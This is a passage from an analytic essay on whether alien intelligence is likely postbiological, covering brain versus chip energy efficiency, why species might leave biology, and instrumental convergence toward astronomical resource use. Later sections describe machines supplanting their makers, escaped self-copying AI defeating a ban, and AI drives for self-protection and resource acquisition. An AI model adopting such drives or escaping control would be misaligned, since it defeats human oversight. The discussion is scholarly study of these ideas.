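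Ma and Guo also use 128 bits, but their number of operations is more than sixty times the top of Sharma's range, which is why their result differs. At 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, the Landauer limit is 2.37 watts. They compare this with the 3 watts the brain uses for computing and communication and conclude that the brain is 79 per cent efficient. With 10¹⁵ operations a second and everything else unchanged, the brain would use about 8,000 times the limit.

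The high count comes from a theory in which small clusters of neurons store information in the exact timing of their spikes. To calculate a cluster's capacity, Ma and Guo assume that spike times can differ by as little as the Planck time, 5.39 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, although a spike lasts about a millisecond. They then treat the fact that their result is close to the Landauer limit as support for the theory. But a high enough count would bring any machine's calculated efficiency close to the limit, so the result cannot be evidence for the count.

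Sandberg's two figures for the gap between the brain's energy use and the physical limit differ by ten orders of magnitude. The smaller figure assumes that every synapse does 1.2 million operations a second, as many as a computer would need to simulate its ion currents in detail. Sandberg gives this gap as a factor of 16.6, but he put the limit at less than half its true value at body temperature, so the gap is less than half that. A simpler model of the neuron needs 13 operations per millisecond instead of 1,200, which raises the corrected gap to about 650. The larger figure relies on a theoretical study that found neural networks lose about one bit of information per spike.

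The simulation count is the weakest of these. A computer may need billions of operations to simulate a splash of water, but that doesn't make the splash an efficient computer. The difficulty of simulating something does not show how many bits it erases, or how many a different machine would have to erase to do the same job. This is also why *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) says such comparisons are meaningful only if they state what the system includes and which uses of energy they count.

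The counts based on actual signals leave a gap of a factor of at least several hundred, and in most cases far more. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel also thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the limit. Riedel pointed out that some biological systems use chemical gradients with billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

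### The dispute over wires

In *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on how much better than a brain a machine could be, Jacob Cannell argues by a different route that the brain is close to the physical limit. He keeps the same count of operations but raises the estimate of the minimum energy each one needs. He was arguing against Yudkowsky, who by Cannell's account had put the brain about six orders of magnitude from the limit.

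Cannell measures energy in electronvolts (eV), each equal to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. At room temperature the Landauer limit is about 0.02 eV. Cannell argues that a bit with so little energy is useless, because random thermal motion would flip it half the time or the operation would take forever. At 0.1 eV the error rate falls to about one in a hundred, and highly reliable bits need about 1 eV.

He then applies this to wiring by picturing a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that use energy every time they pass a bit to the next tile. Moving a bit therefore takes 0.1 to 1 eV per nanometre, or roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), which is close to what wires on real chips use. At an average of 10 bits a second, all the wiring in a brain would use between 0.1 and 1 watt.

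Synapses add about the same amount. Cannell treats a synaptic event as an analogue multiplication with a precision of up to 8 bits. An analogue device gets its precision by averaging over many noisy charge carriers, and 8 bits requires about 100,000 of them. He puts the brain's power use at about 10 watts, which is within a factor of ten or so of his limit.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that thermodynamics requires none of this extra energy. A reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit and has to dissipate only kT ln 2. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Multiplication also doesn't have to be analogue. The paper puts the minimum for a digital multiplication of two 8-bit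 numbers below 0.32 eV, the energy needed to erase the sixteen input bits, compared with about 6,000 eV in Cannell's estimate.

0.32 eV is too low for digital circuits as engineers now build them, because it assumes that the circuit can clear its intermediate results without irreversibly erasing them. A conventional multiplier has a few hundred gates. If each erases a bit or two at the Landauer limit, the total is nearer 10 eV, which is still hundreds of times below Cannell's number. The total reaches thousands of eV only if each gate uses about 1 eV and each stretch of wire between gates uses about 1 eV more. So the argument depends on whether gates and wires must use that much energy.

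For wires, the evidence is against Cannell. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, the physicist Steven Byrnes explains that the voltage along a short wire rises everywhere at practically the same moment. No tile copies a bit from its neighbour, so the wire erases nothing along the way. Chips lose so much energy in their wires because designers use the same voltage for wires and transistors. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a signal well clear of the noise. The loss grows with the square of the voltage, so wires lose about 500,000 times as much energy as they would at 0.7 millivolts. Byrnes lists some possible remedies, such as tiny voltage converters and switches with moving parts. He calls savings on that scale "very hard but not impossible" and does not expect them soon.

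A commercial coaxial cable is also a counterexample. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, which reports the outcome of a small prize contest on Cannell's claims, includes a calculation for 100 metres of the cable. If 1 watt of signal goes in, 94 milliwatts come out and the rest turns into heat. The cable can carry about 160 billion bits a second, so it loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, about 200 times less than the lower of Cannell's figures. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk in favour of Cannell's view, now thinks the tile model is probably invalid.

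A coaxial cable is thousands of times thicker than an axon, so the weaker claim that it is hard to make wires that are very thin, very dense and also energy-efficient may still be true. Cannell replied to his critics that he had meant the limits of conventional computers, the kind people know how to build now, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. On that reading, the brain could be close to the best that anyone can do with ordinary wires and switches, which would matter for a forecast of the next twenty years. But P2 is about lineages that may have had millions of years to find something better, so the limits of present engineering are a poor guide to what they could build.

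### Computing without erasing

Computing may take even less energy than the Landauer limit suggests, because a computer can avoid most erasure. It can run a calculation while keeping every intermediate result, copy the answer into blank memory, and then run the calculation backwards. The backward run returns the working memory to its starting state without erasing anything. Only the answer remains, and erasing it takes energy when the space is eventually needed.

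The method needs extra memory and about twice as many steps. It also has to run slowly, because in most designs a step gives off less heat only if it takes longer. Correcting errors uses energy too, because the machine has to discard the record of each one. Sandberg expects computing to keep using a lot of energy in the present era unless the machines are extremely slow and cold.

David Wolpert, who works on the thermodynamics of computation, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that statistical physicists see reversible computing as "a non-starter" and that leading physics journals rarely publish on it. He added that much of the original theory predates the field's modern tools. Cannell, however, expects that reversible machines could eventually beat the brain, though perhaps never at room temperature on Earth.

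Perrier (2025) argues in *Watts-Per-Intelligence* that intelligence requires a minimum amount of energy, however efficient the hardware. The proof assumes that a system's intelligence, measured by its performance on a set of tasks, is at most a constant α times the number of irreversible operations it performs. Each unit of intelligence therefore requires at least kT ln 2 / α joules. Once the hardware wastes no energy, the only way to improve is to raise α, which means getting more intelligence from each irreversible operation.

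The theorem depends on this assumption, which Perrier justifies by arguing that planning merges many imagined futures into one decision, and that merging and forgetting both lose information. But a reversible machine could explore the futures, copy out the decision and then undo the exploration, erasing very little for each plan. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how far the link between irreversibility and intelligence holds. The value of α is also unknown, so the theorem does not yet give a figure in watts for any mind.

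If reversible computing is practical, b in the formula could become very small, and the brain's distance from the best possible machine would have no obvious upper bound. If it is not, the brain is still hundreds to tens of millions of times above the limit by the counts based on real signals, so P2 can be true without reversible computing.

### Brains against chips, one operation at a time

None of this shows that any existing machine uses less energy than a brain. For single operations, *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) estimates that the brain performs between 3.5 and 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. It multiplies the number of synapses by an average of 0.7 spikes a second and divides by 20 watts. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey perform fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, though some that calculate with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or pass that figure.

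The newer hardware Sharma lists includes the R200, a chip Nvidia released in 2026. Its peak of about 25 trillion 4-bit operations per joule is within Olin-Ammentorp's range for the brain. The chip's 2024 predecessor had a higher peak, about 40 trillion, because it drew roughly half the power. The R200 makes up for this with much faster memory, so it wastes less energy when running real workloads.

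Peak efficiency figures overstate what chips achieve in practice because they leave out the energy used to move data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites estimates that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules, some 64,000 times as much. Sharma accounts for such losses and estimates that AI hardware in 2026 sustains about 1 trillion operations per joule. Compared with that figure, the brain is 3.5 to 35 times as efficient by Olin-Ammentorp's count of its operations, and 50 to 5,000 times as efficient by Sharma's higher count. The size of the advantage depends mostly on how much arithmetic a synapse is assumed to do.

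### Brains against chips on finished work

Counting words avoids that problem. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain spends about 6 joules on each word. Olin-Ammentorp compared this with published measurements for twelve language models on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, and found that the models used clearly less energy per word. The brain's figure includes the energy it spends on other things during speech, such as seeing and keeping the body alive. Olin-Ammentorp argues that this energy should count because a brain cannot switch those functions off to save it.

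The models' advantage depends on serving many users at once, because each reading of the parameters from memory can then serve a whole batch of requests. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token as roughly m + k/b, where b here is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy for reading the parameters and m is the energy for each request's own arithmetic. With one user, the machine uses all of k for every token. A brain is efficient even though it always serves one user. Its synapses also store an estimated 59 to 590 terabytes, 200 to 2,000 times as much as the largest memory on any chip in the survey.

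The brain's energy advantage is even greater for learning. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that 25 years of human life, at 100 watts for the whole body, uses about 22 megawatt-hours, roughly the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters. Training large models takes thousands of megawatt-hours. However, a company trains a model once and then runs it for everyone. If training takes 1,000 megawatt-hours and the model then writes a trillion words, training adds 3.6 joules per word. If the model wrote a hundredth as many words, training would add 360 joules per word, and the brain would be far more efficient.

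A model that uses little energy per word can still use a lot per job, because models write so much. Based on the speed and average task time that Artificial Analysis measured, Claude Fable 5.2 at its max setting could write about 270,000 tokens on a single task, or about 135,000 words at two tokens a word. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much energy the model uses per word. At 1 joule a word, the task would use as much energy as a brain does in just under two hours. At 6 joules, it would use as much as a brain does in more than eleven hours, which is about the median time that professionals spent on the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The model would therefore use less energy than the professional's brain on a long project and more on a short one, and it would be less efficient on any job it failed to finish.

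### The claim that energy rules out superintelligence

In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half the power humanity uses. He expected computers to take about 120 years to match the brain's energy efficiency. Sandberg points out that Krauss's power estimate implies at least 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, which is higher than most estimates for the brain.

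Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, made the most detailed case. They proposed an equation for the power that a superintelligence would need:

E = E(brain) × f × G × s.

Here E(brain) is 12 watts, f is how many times more energy-efficient brains are than computers, G is the number of people the system has to outdo, and s is the factor by which it has to outdo them. The paper sets s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours. With G at 8 billion, the formula gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, trillions of times the generating capacity of the United States. With G at 1, it still gives 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times that capacity.

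Almost all of this comes from f, which Stiefel and Coggan put at 2.7 × 10¹³. They based it on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain down to its molecules. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts and more than eight hours. Stiefel and Coggan scaled the power up to a human brain, which gave 2.7 gigawatts, and put the brain's advantage at 9 × 10⁸. (2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is nearer 2 × 10⁸, but the difference hardly matters here.) They then multiplied by 30,000 because the simulation ran about that many times slower than a real brain.

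So f reflects the energy needed to simulate brain tissue in fine detail. To apply it to intelligence in general, Stiefel and Coggan had to assume that any equally intelligent system must do the same amount of computation, and they explicitly ruled out clever shortcuts. They allowed that a less detailed simulation might reduce the energy needed by a factor of 1,000.

Later evidence counts against that assumption. By Stiefel and Coggan's equation, a machine that merely equalled one human brain would need 3.2 × 10¹⁴ watts, or 3.2 × 10¹¹ with the thousandfold saving. By Sharma's figures, all the world's data centres used about 4.7 × 10¹⁰ watts in 2024, only part of it for AI. Yet the best AI model now matches or beats professionals on about two-fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Stiefel and Coggan excluded success in limited domains, but these projects come from too many fields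 to count as one limited domain, and the models do them without simulating any ion channels. Stiefel and Coggan could still answer that nobody has yet built a superintelligence whose power use we could measure.

Prices have fallen even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

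The price of an answer can fall without any fall in energy use, because the price also covers chips, buildings, staff and profit, and a seller may accept a smaller margin. Sandberg cites a historical trend in which the energy per operation halved every 1.57 years, an improvement of about 1.6 times a year. If that pace had continued, better hardware would explain only a small part of a 13-fold fall in price. Smaller models and better software explain some of the rest, and they save energy by needing fewer operations. Epoch AI's figure does not separate these energy savings from savings unrelated to energy.

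Price can still give an upper limit on the machine's energy use, because a seller who covers the electricity bill cannot use more electricity than the price would buy. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the early 2025 price of 30 cents a question would buy 3 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a brain for 150 hours, so a brain might have used far less energy than the machine on such questions. By mid-2026 the price was 0.04 cents, which would buy about 14 kilojoules, the energy a brain uses in 12 minutes. A person who took longer than that over a question was certain to use more energy than the machine, excluding the energy that went into training the model and educating the person.

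### What P2 can claim about energy

A defender of P2 is safest claiming that physics allows computation at least a few hundred times, and perhaps many millions of times, more energy-efficient than the brain's. Engineers have not yet shown how much of that improvement a working mind could use. The claim that machines already think on less energy than brains is too strong. Brains still perform more sustained operations per joule, and they use less energy to learn and to serve one user at a time. Machines use less energy per word when they work in large batches, and probably less on some whole tasks. The claim that brains are close to the physical limits is weaker still, because the results that support it depend on an inflated count of operations or on an energy requirement for wires that physics does not impose.

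The argument as a whole could hold even if hardware never became more efficient. Sharma calculates that hardware with the efficiency of 2026 could run the equivalent of about 4 × 10²² human brains on the full output of the Sun, give or take a factor of ten. A lineage that preferred machines because they are fast, can be copied, or can survive in space could therefore accept wasting a good deal of energy on each thought.

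## Whether technological species leave biology behind

P2 concerns what physics allows. P3 is the further claim that, given enough time, technological lineages do end up running on the better substrates. A species might convert itself gradually, with implants and redesigned tissue, or copy its members' minds into machines. Machines it had built might instead displace it, or grow to make up most of the civilisation, leaving a biological minority. Conversion and copying probably require the species to want the change, but the other two routes do not.

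### Dick's Intelligence Principle

Steven Dick makes the fullest case for P3 in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003). He argues that we may live in a "postbiological universe", in which most intelligence is no longer biological. His argument has three premises.

- Extraterrestrial intelligence could be billions of years old. The oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence takes five billion years to evolve, as it roughly did on Earth, it could have first appeared 7.5 billion years ago.
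- Technological civilisations last more than 100 years, and probably far longer.
- In the long run, cultural evolution (change in what people learn from each other, rather than in their genes) overtakes biological evolution and produces something far beyond biological intelligence.

The only direct evidence on how long technological civilisations last is our own century or so of radio. Dick adds that an impact large enough to bring down a civilisation might happen every 300,000 years, and one like the impact that killed the dinosaurs every few tens of millions of years. A civilisation that could survive these, or had moved partly into space, might last for billions of years.

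Dick's Intelligence Principle predicts the direction of cultural evolution. It holds that the central force is the drive to maintain, improve and perpetuate knowledge and intelligence, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". Dick attributes this to competition. Larger brains helped *Homo sapiens* outcompete other hominids, and a society that passes up the chance to become more intelligent does so "at its own peril". He expects AI to matter most, because the structure of the brain limits what genetic engineering can do. Ćirković and Robert Bradbury built on the principle in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, proposing that old machine cultures move to the cold outer Galaxy.

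Dick admits that no theory of cultural evolution is widely accepted, and that without one we can only extrapolate present trends. The principle also does not by itself imply P3, because it is about intelligence and P3 is about substrate. A society that builds intelligent machines and takes their advice has become more intelligent, but its members may still be biological.

Dick partly fills this gap with a warning that MacGowan and Ordway gave in 1966. They argued that any society that develops highly intelligent automata must resign itself to their control. The only way to prevent this, they thought, was to keep the machines well below the society's own intelligence and regularly destroy them or clear their memories. If they were right, machines could supplant a species that had never decided to give up biology. But a cautious society might well take these precautions.

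Dick proposes that a civilisation becomes a mixture of biology and machinery after about 100 years of advanced technology, and is almost certainly postbiological after 1,000. Dick then compares a thousand biological years with the billion or so years that intelligence has had to develop, and concludes that only one civilisation in a million is biological. But this ratio of durations gives the right proportion of civilisations only if practically all of them survive their first thousand years and then last for a billion.

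### The short window

Other writers start from the possibility that the biological phase is brief. Schneider calls this the "short window observation", according to Gizmodo. In *Looking for E.T.?*, the astronomer Seth Shostak says that a society able to contact the cosmos is "at most only a few hundred years away" from switching to artificial intelligence. In a 2017 editorial, *Introduction*, he expects machines with general intelligence within a century or two of the first radio transmitters and lasers.

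In Nautilus' *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (2015), the cosmologist Martin Rees estimates that humans have one or two more centuries before machines take over. He adds that life elsewhere is unlikely to be at our stage of development. A planet where life lagged behind ours would show no sign of technology, while life around an older star could be a billion years ahead. We would therefore be unlikely to detect aliens in the "brief sliver of time" before machines took over.

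Suppose a lineage spends 500 years as a biological civilisation with radio, and its machine successors last a million years. Someone who encounters the lineage at a random moment in that history has a 500 / 1,000,500 chance, or about 0.05 per cent, of finding it still biological.

This figure assumes that every lineage has machine successors and that they last a long time. If only one lineage in 100 has successors, and the others die out after 500 years, the chance of finding biology rises to about 5 per cent. If only one in 2,000 does, finding biology is as likely as finding machines. If every lineage has successors but they survive for only 5,000 years, the chance of finding biology is about 9 per cent.

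The calculation cannot be evidence for P3 because it assumes that successors exist and last, which is more or less what P3 claims. It only works out whom we should expect to meet if P3 is true. The evidence in the short-window argument is the forecast that machines will overtake us within a few centuries, and recent progress supports part of it. Little more than a century after the first radio transmissions, AI already does some professional work as well as people do. This suggests that machine intelligence can follow radio quickly, but not that biology then disappears.

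The 0.05 per cent also assumes that we meet civilisations in proportion to how long they last. Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020) show in *Contact Inequality* that if lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with mean τ, and the chance of detection is proportional to lifetime, the intelligences we detect will have a mean lifetime of 2τ. They compare this to an old forest, where trees over a thousand years old might be 1 per cent of all the trees that ever live there but 10 per cent of those standing today. The effect favours long-lived biological civilisations as much as long-lived machines, because it depends on lifetime rather than substrate. Kipping and colleagues note that it would reverse if longer-lived intelligences were less likely to be detectable over their whole lifetimes.

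Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, gives a reason why they might be (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence). In Garrett's model, technology grows exponentially at rate α, and we can detect it only between a lowest level K_min and a highest level K_max, because anything more advanced would use physics we do not know. The detectable phase therefore lasts

τ_d = (1/α) ln(K_max / K_min).

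If K_max is a million times K_min, the phase lasts about 500 years for technology that doubles every 25 years. If postbiological technology doubles in under a year, the phase lasts less than about 20 years. In the example above, if we could detect the machines for only 20 of their million years but biology for all 500 of its years, 96 per cent of encounters would be with biology.

Garrett's objection applies more strongly to radio searches than to searches for astronomical engineering. Garrett recommends looking for waste heat because conservation of energy makes it detectable whatever technology produces it.

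### A simulation with the Drake equation

In an article for The Conversation, Rees suggests that long-lived machines should change how we read the Drake equation, which estimates N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

R\* is the rate at which stars form, f_p is the share of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets for each of those stars. The next three factors are the shares of these planets that develop life, intelligence and detectable technology. L is the average time a civilisation stays detectable.

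In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, De Visscher (2020) ran two linked versions of the Drake equation, one for biological intelligence and one for AI. Most of the factors are very uncertain, so each simulation drew them at random from wide ranges 100,000 times. The share of intelligent species that learn to communicate across interstellar space ranged from one in 100 to all of them. De Visscher assumed that creating AI is an equally difficult further step, so the range for AI started at one in 10,000. Lifetimes ranged from 100 years to ten billion, with different medians in the three scenarios below.

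| Median lifetimes | AI dominates the Milky Way | Biology dominates | Neither exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology 1,000 years, AI 1 million | 48.2% | 15.7% | 36.1% |
| Both 1 million | 48.0% | 29.1% | 22.9% |
| Biology 1,000 years, AI 100 million | 75.0% | 3.4% | 21.6% |

For the whole visible universe, AI dominated in more than 99 per cent of draws in each scenario. De Visscher calls the conclusion very robust, but much of it comes from counting a galaxy as dominated by AI whenever the equation gives more than one AI civilisation, however many biological ones there are.

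In the scenario with equal lifetimes, biological civilisations are about 100 times more numerous than AI ones. Their median number is 68 per galaxy, so they exist in more than half of the draws, while AI exists in 48 per cent. By this rule, AI still dominates more often. De Visscher defends the rule by arguing that AI would spread orders of magnitude faster than its makers, and says that the conclusion depends on it.

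De Visscher also assumed values for the probability that a species creates AI and for how long AI lasts. A defender of P3 mainly needs to establish these two quantities, so the simulation cannot support P3. The simulation does show that long lifetimes could make up for AI being hard to create.

### Reasons to stay biological

A species might value its own form and use machines for their faster or more efficient thinking without wanting to become machines itself. People who enjoy food, touch and raising children may not want to give these up for faster thought, and may doubt that a copy of their mind would be them. Schneider expects that people who suspect AI isn't conscious would view a postbiological future with dismay. In her Nautilus essay, she also allows that some superintelligent AIs might put a "design ceiling" on their own minds to stay like the species they came from.

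Governments might forbid the shift to non-biological intelligence. In 2002 the political theorist Francis Fukuyama argued for regulating biotechnology to preserve human nature. Dick replies that such objections ignore cultural evolution and may lose their force as the Intelligence Principle takes effect. This reply is circular because it relies on the principle overcoming such objections, which is what Fukuyama and Dick disagree about.

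A species might also keep its machines as tools. According to Dick, Tipler imagined his self-replicating probes staying under the control of a flesh-and-blood species. P3 would then be false for that species, but this would weaken the later premises only slightly, since the tools could still take planets apart.

Some technological species will die out before they can leave biology behind. Kipping and colleagues report that the lifetimes of past human civilisations fit an exponential distribution with a mean of 336 years. If technological species died out at that rate, 55 per cent would last 200 years and 23 per cent would last 500. That rate is probably too pessimistic because, as Dick points out, individual civilisations have fallen many times while human civilisation as a whole has survived. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025) cites Frank Drake's guess that civilisations stay detectable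 for about 10,000 years on average. If that were the mean, 95 per cent would last 500 years.

Early death would therefore have to be very common to prevent most lineages from changing, although Garrett has argued elsewhere that AI itself could cause it. A later paper in the series, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), points out that technology can outlast its creators. But an abandoned beacon or empty habitat would have no mind, so it would not be the kind of successor P3 requires.

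The move away from biology might not be permanent either. Ćirković (2018), in *Post-postbiological evolution?*, argues that many postbiological lineages would eventually merge back into the living universe, until nobody could tell their products from nature. The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf, quoted in Afflictor's *Is Biological Intelligence Really A Universal Dead-End*, imagines a civilisation "turning away from machine fantasies" for a quieter and more efficient organic life. Efficiency alone is a weak reason for an old civilisation to do this, because physics allows computers far more energy-efficient than brains.

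Both sides rely heavily on humanity as a guide, but humans have not made the transition P3 describes, so we are not even one example of it. Schneider nonetheless judges "from the human experience" that it may take only a few hundred years.

### What favours machines

Defenders of P3 can answer many of these objections by pointing out that machines can become the larger part of a civilisation without anyone choosing to leave biology or dying. Machines only have to multiply faster than people. If they start with a thousandth as much economic activity as the biological part, and the ratio grows by 1 per cent a year, their activity will equal that of the biological part after about 700 years and be a thousand times greater after another 700.

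The view that competition will push biology aside is hard to reconcile with what some writers expect to happen afterward. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio say that posthuman evolution will not involve natural selection, so it need not be aggressive or expansionist. Ćirković (2008) similarly argues in *Against the Empire* that motives such as leaving many descendants lose their influence after the transition. But if minds copy themselves with variations and compete for limited hardware, natural selection acts on them whatever they are made of. Anyone who expects competition to displace biology therefore has to explain why it would stop once machines had won. One possible explanation is that a single machine government would end it.

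Space travel also favours machines by affecting which lineages spread. Rees expects posthumans to make the long journeys between stars, though some of them might be organic creatures who had "won the battle with death". Even so, if a hundred biological species stayed at home and one machine lineage settled a million planetary systems, almost every inhabited system would contain machines.

The argument also does not require every lineage to leave biology. In the earlier example, 100 old lineages each had a one-in-ten chance of building something visible. If only a tenth of lineages leave biology, and only those can build anything visible, each lineage's chance falls to one in 100, and the chance that we see nothing rises from about three in 100,000 to 37 per cent. With 1,000 lineages, it falls back to about four in 100,000. If many lineages stay biological, the argument needs more lineages,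 unless a single expansionist one is enough.

### A civilisation that refuses

The replies are weakest against a biological civilisation that governs itself well, has ended war, uses capable machines as tools, and bans any machine mind that could act independently or replace its citizens. The 2024 study in the series, *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, includes two futures in which human technology stays on Earth and settles into a long-term steady state. Such a society might be able to keep the ban.

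Competition would not necessarily undermine such a ban. A strong enough government can stop citizens from gaining an advantage through forbidden machines, and Dick's warning about "peril" applies only to a civilisation with rivals. A civilisation with no neighbours has no outside rivals. Many civilisations could be in this position if the argument is right to conclude that powerful expansionist agents are absent from our surroundings.

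Copying is a greater threat, because one escaped system could multiply. If the ban has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year, it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years and less than a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting ten million. But the risk may not stay constant. If the chance of failure is 10 per cent in the first century and halves every century after that, the ban has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever. A well-governed society might achieve such a decline by learning from near misses. Thorough policing, however, could lead to the global totalitarianism that Ćirković considers the most persistent threat to advanced civilisations, though a ban that citizens supported would need less policing.

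Space travel makes a ban on leaving biology behind harder to enforce. If a colony 50 light-years away broke the ban, the home world would not hear of it for 50 years and could do little in time. A civilisation that wants to keep its ban therefore has a good reason not to found distant colonies. The lineages that spread widely would mostly be ones that never had a ban or failed to keep it.

Even one such civilisation would make P3 false as a claim about every lasting lineage. A modest number would also greatly change the short-window figure. If one lineage in ten refuses to leave biology behind and lasts a million years, a random encounter would be with a biological civilisation about 10 per cent of the time, instead of 0.05 per cent. Blocking the wider argument is harder, because nearly every old civilisation would have to refuse. Most would also have to limit their energy use, since machines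 under their control could do the building for them.

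## Whether capable optimisers would seek astronomical resources

P4 is the claim that at least some postbiological agents seek far more matter and energy than a planet supplies. The usual argument is that more resources help with almost any goal, so we can expect agents to want them even if we don't know their other goals. This argument comes from the theory of machine intelligence, where an "optimiser" is any agent that reliably steers the world toward outcomes it ranks highly, whatever those outcomes are.

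### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, acquire resources, and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would be present unless someone explicitly counteracted them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) extends this reasoning to space, arguing that such systems would have a motive to explore it because most resources are there, and to do so quickly because arriving first would be an advantage.

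In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom split the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue similar intermediate goals. Bostrom avoided calling these intermediate goals "drives" because the word suggests an urge. An agent can pursue a goal without craving it, as people do when they file tax returns to stay out of trouble, and an alien optimiser could take a star apart in the same way.

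Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. Their universe consists of separate regions, and resources from one region can pay for actions in another. Suppose an agent does not care what happens in some region. They prove that every optimal plan collects resources there if three conditions hold:

- collecting the resources pays back whatever it uses up;
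- the surplus is enough to carry out some plan elsewhere;
- that plan has a better outcome than anything the agent could achieve without the surplus.

An agent that does care about the region will still exploit it if it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose there. So an agent would leave a star alone only if it valued the untouched star more than anything it could do with the star's output. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that their theorems are not mathematically difficult. For P4, the third condition is the hard one to satisfy, since some agents might have no use for a star's worth of power.

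### How much is enough

Let u(R) be the value an agent puts on the best outcome it can achieve with power R. Moving from R₁ to R₂ raises its expected utility if

q × [u(R₂) − u(R₁)] > C,

where q is the chance that the attempt succeeds and C is the expected loss from trying, measured in the same units as u. If trying costs nothing, any agent whose utility rises with R should try. If it costs something, the answer depends on how much u still rises once R is already very large.

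The table compares three utility functions, using about 10¹⁷ watts for a planet, 4 × 10²⁶ for a star and 4 × 10³⁷ for a galaxy. The satiable agent reaches half its maximum utility at 10¹³ watts, about as much power as humanity generates.

| Agent | u(R) | Gain from planet to star | Gain from star to galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | R / 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Logarithmic | ln R | 22 | 25 |
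| Satiable | R / (R + 10¹³) | 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The linear agent might count happy lives or paperclips, and value the trillionth as much as the first. It would gamble its whole planet on a one-in-a-billion chance of getting a star. The logarithmic agent values each extra watt less than the one before, yet it gains slightly more from the step to a galaxy than from the step to a star. So diminishing returns defeat P4 only if they diminish so sharply that utility approaches a ceiling.

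A planet's supply already gives the satiable agent 99.99 per cent of the utility it could ever have, so it would not try to acquire a star if the attempt had more than about a one-in-10,000 chance of ruining what it has.

An agent can also have a use for more resources even when its goal looks satiable. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use further resources to check repeatedly that they meet the specification. Each check adds less confidence than the last, but the agent has no better use for the resources, so it keeps checking as long as doing so has no downside.

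The example shows that a modest goal does not guarantee modest use of resources, but it is weak evidence that an agent would rebuild stars. If each independent check catches 90 per cent of the remaining errors, twenty checks reduce the chance of an error by a factor of 10²⁰, without needing the resources of a star. The agent would need astronomical resources only for doubts that shrink slowly as it uses more resources, such as whether some distant threat will destroy the paperclips. If the chance of failure falls as 10¹³ / (R + 10¹³), the agent has the same utility function as the satiable agent in the table.

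The paperclip agent might still expand where a satiable society would not, because C is smaller for it. A society might have to give up safety, leisure or an unspoiled sky to build a Dyson swarm. The paperclip agent doesn't care about any of these, so its C includes only the danger that expansion poses to the paperclips, for example by creating rivals.

Agents that settle for "good enough" are harder to predict. The economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1956 that an agent could satisfice, accepting any plan that passes a set threshold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that a plan to build a powerful helper that maximises would also pass. A satisficer might therefore stay at home or start an expansion, depending on which acceptable plan it finds first.

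Even an agent that discounts the future exponentially might find it worthwhile to keep expanding, although the speed of light limits its resources to polynomial growth. Bostrom argues that discounting shrinks the value of the resources used for a distant future launch by the same factor as the launch's benefit, so only the delay between the two counts against launching. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a benefit that arrives 1,000 years after launch has to be worth about 21,000 times the resources used. That is a high return by human standards, but a small one if a single launch can secure a star.

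### Critics of the thesis

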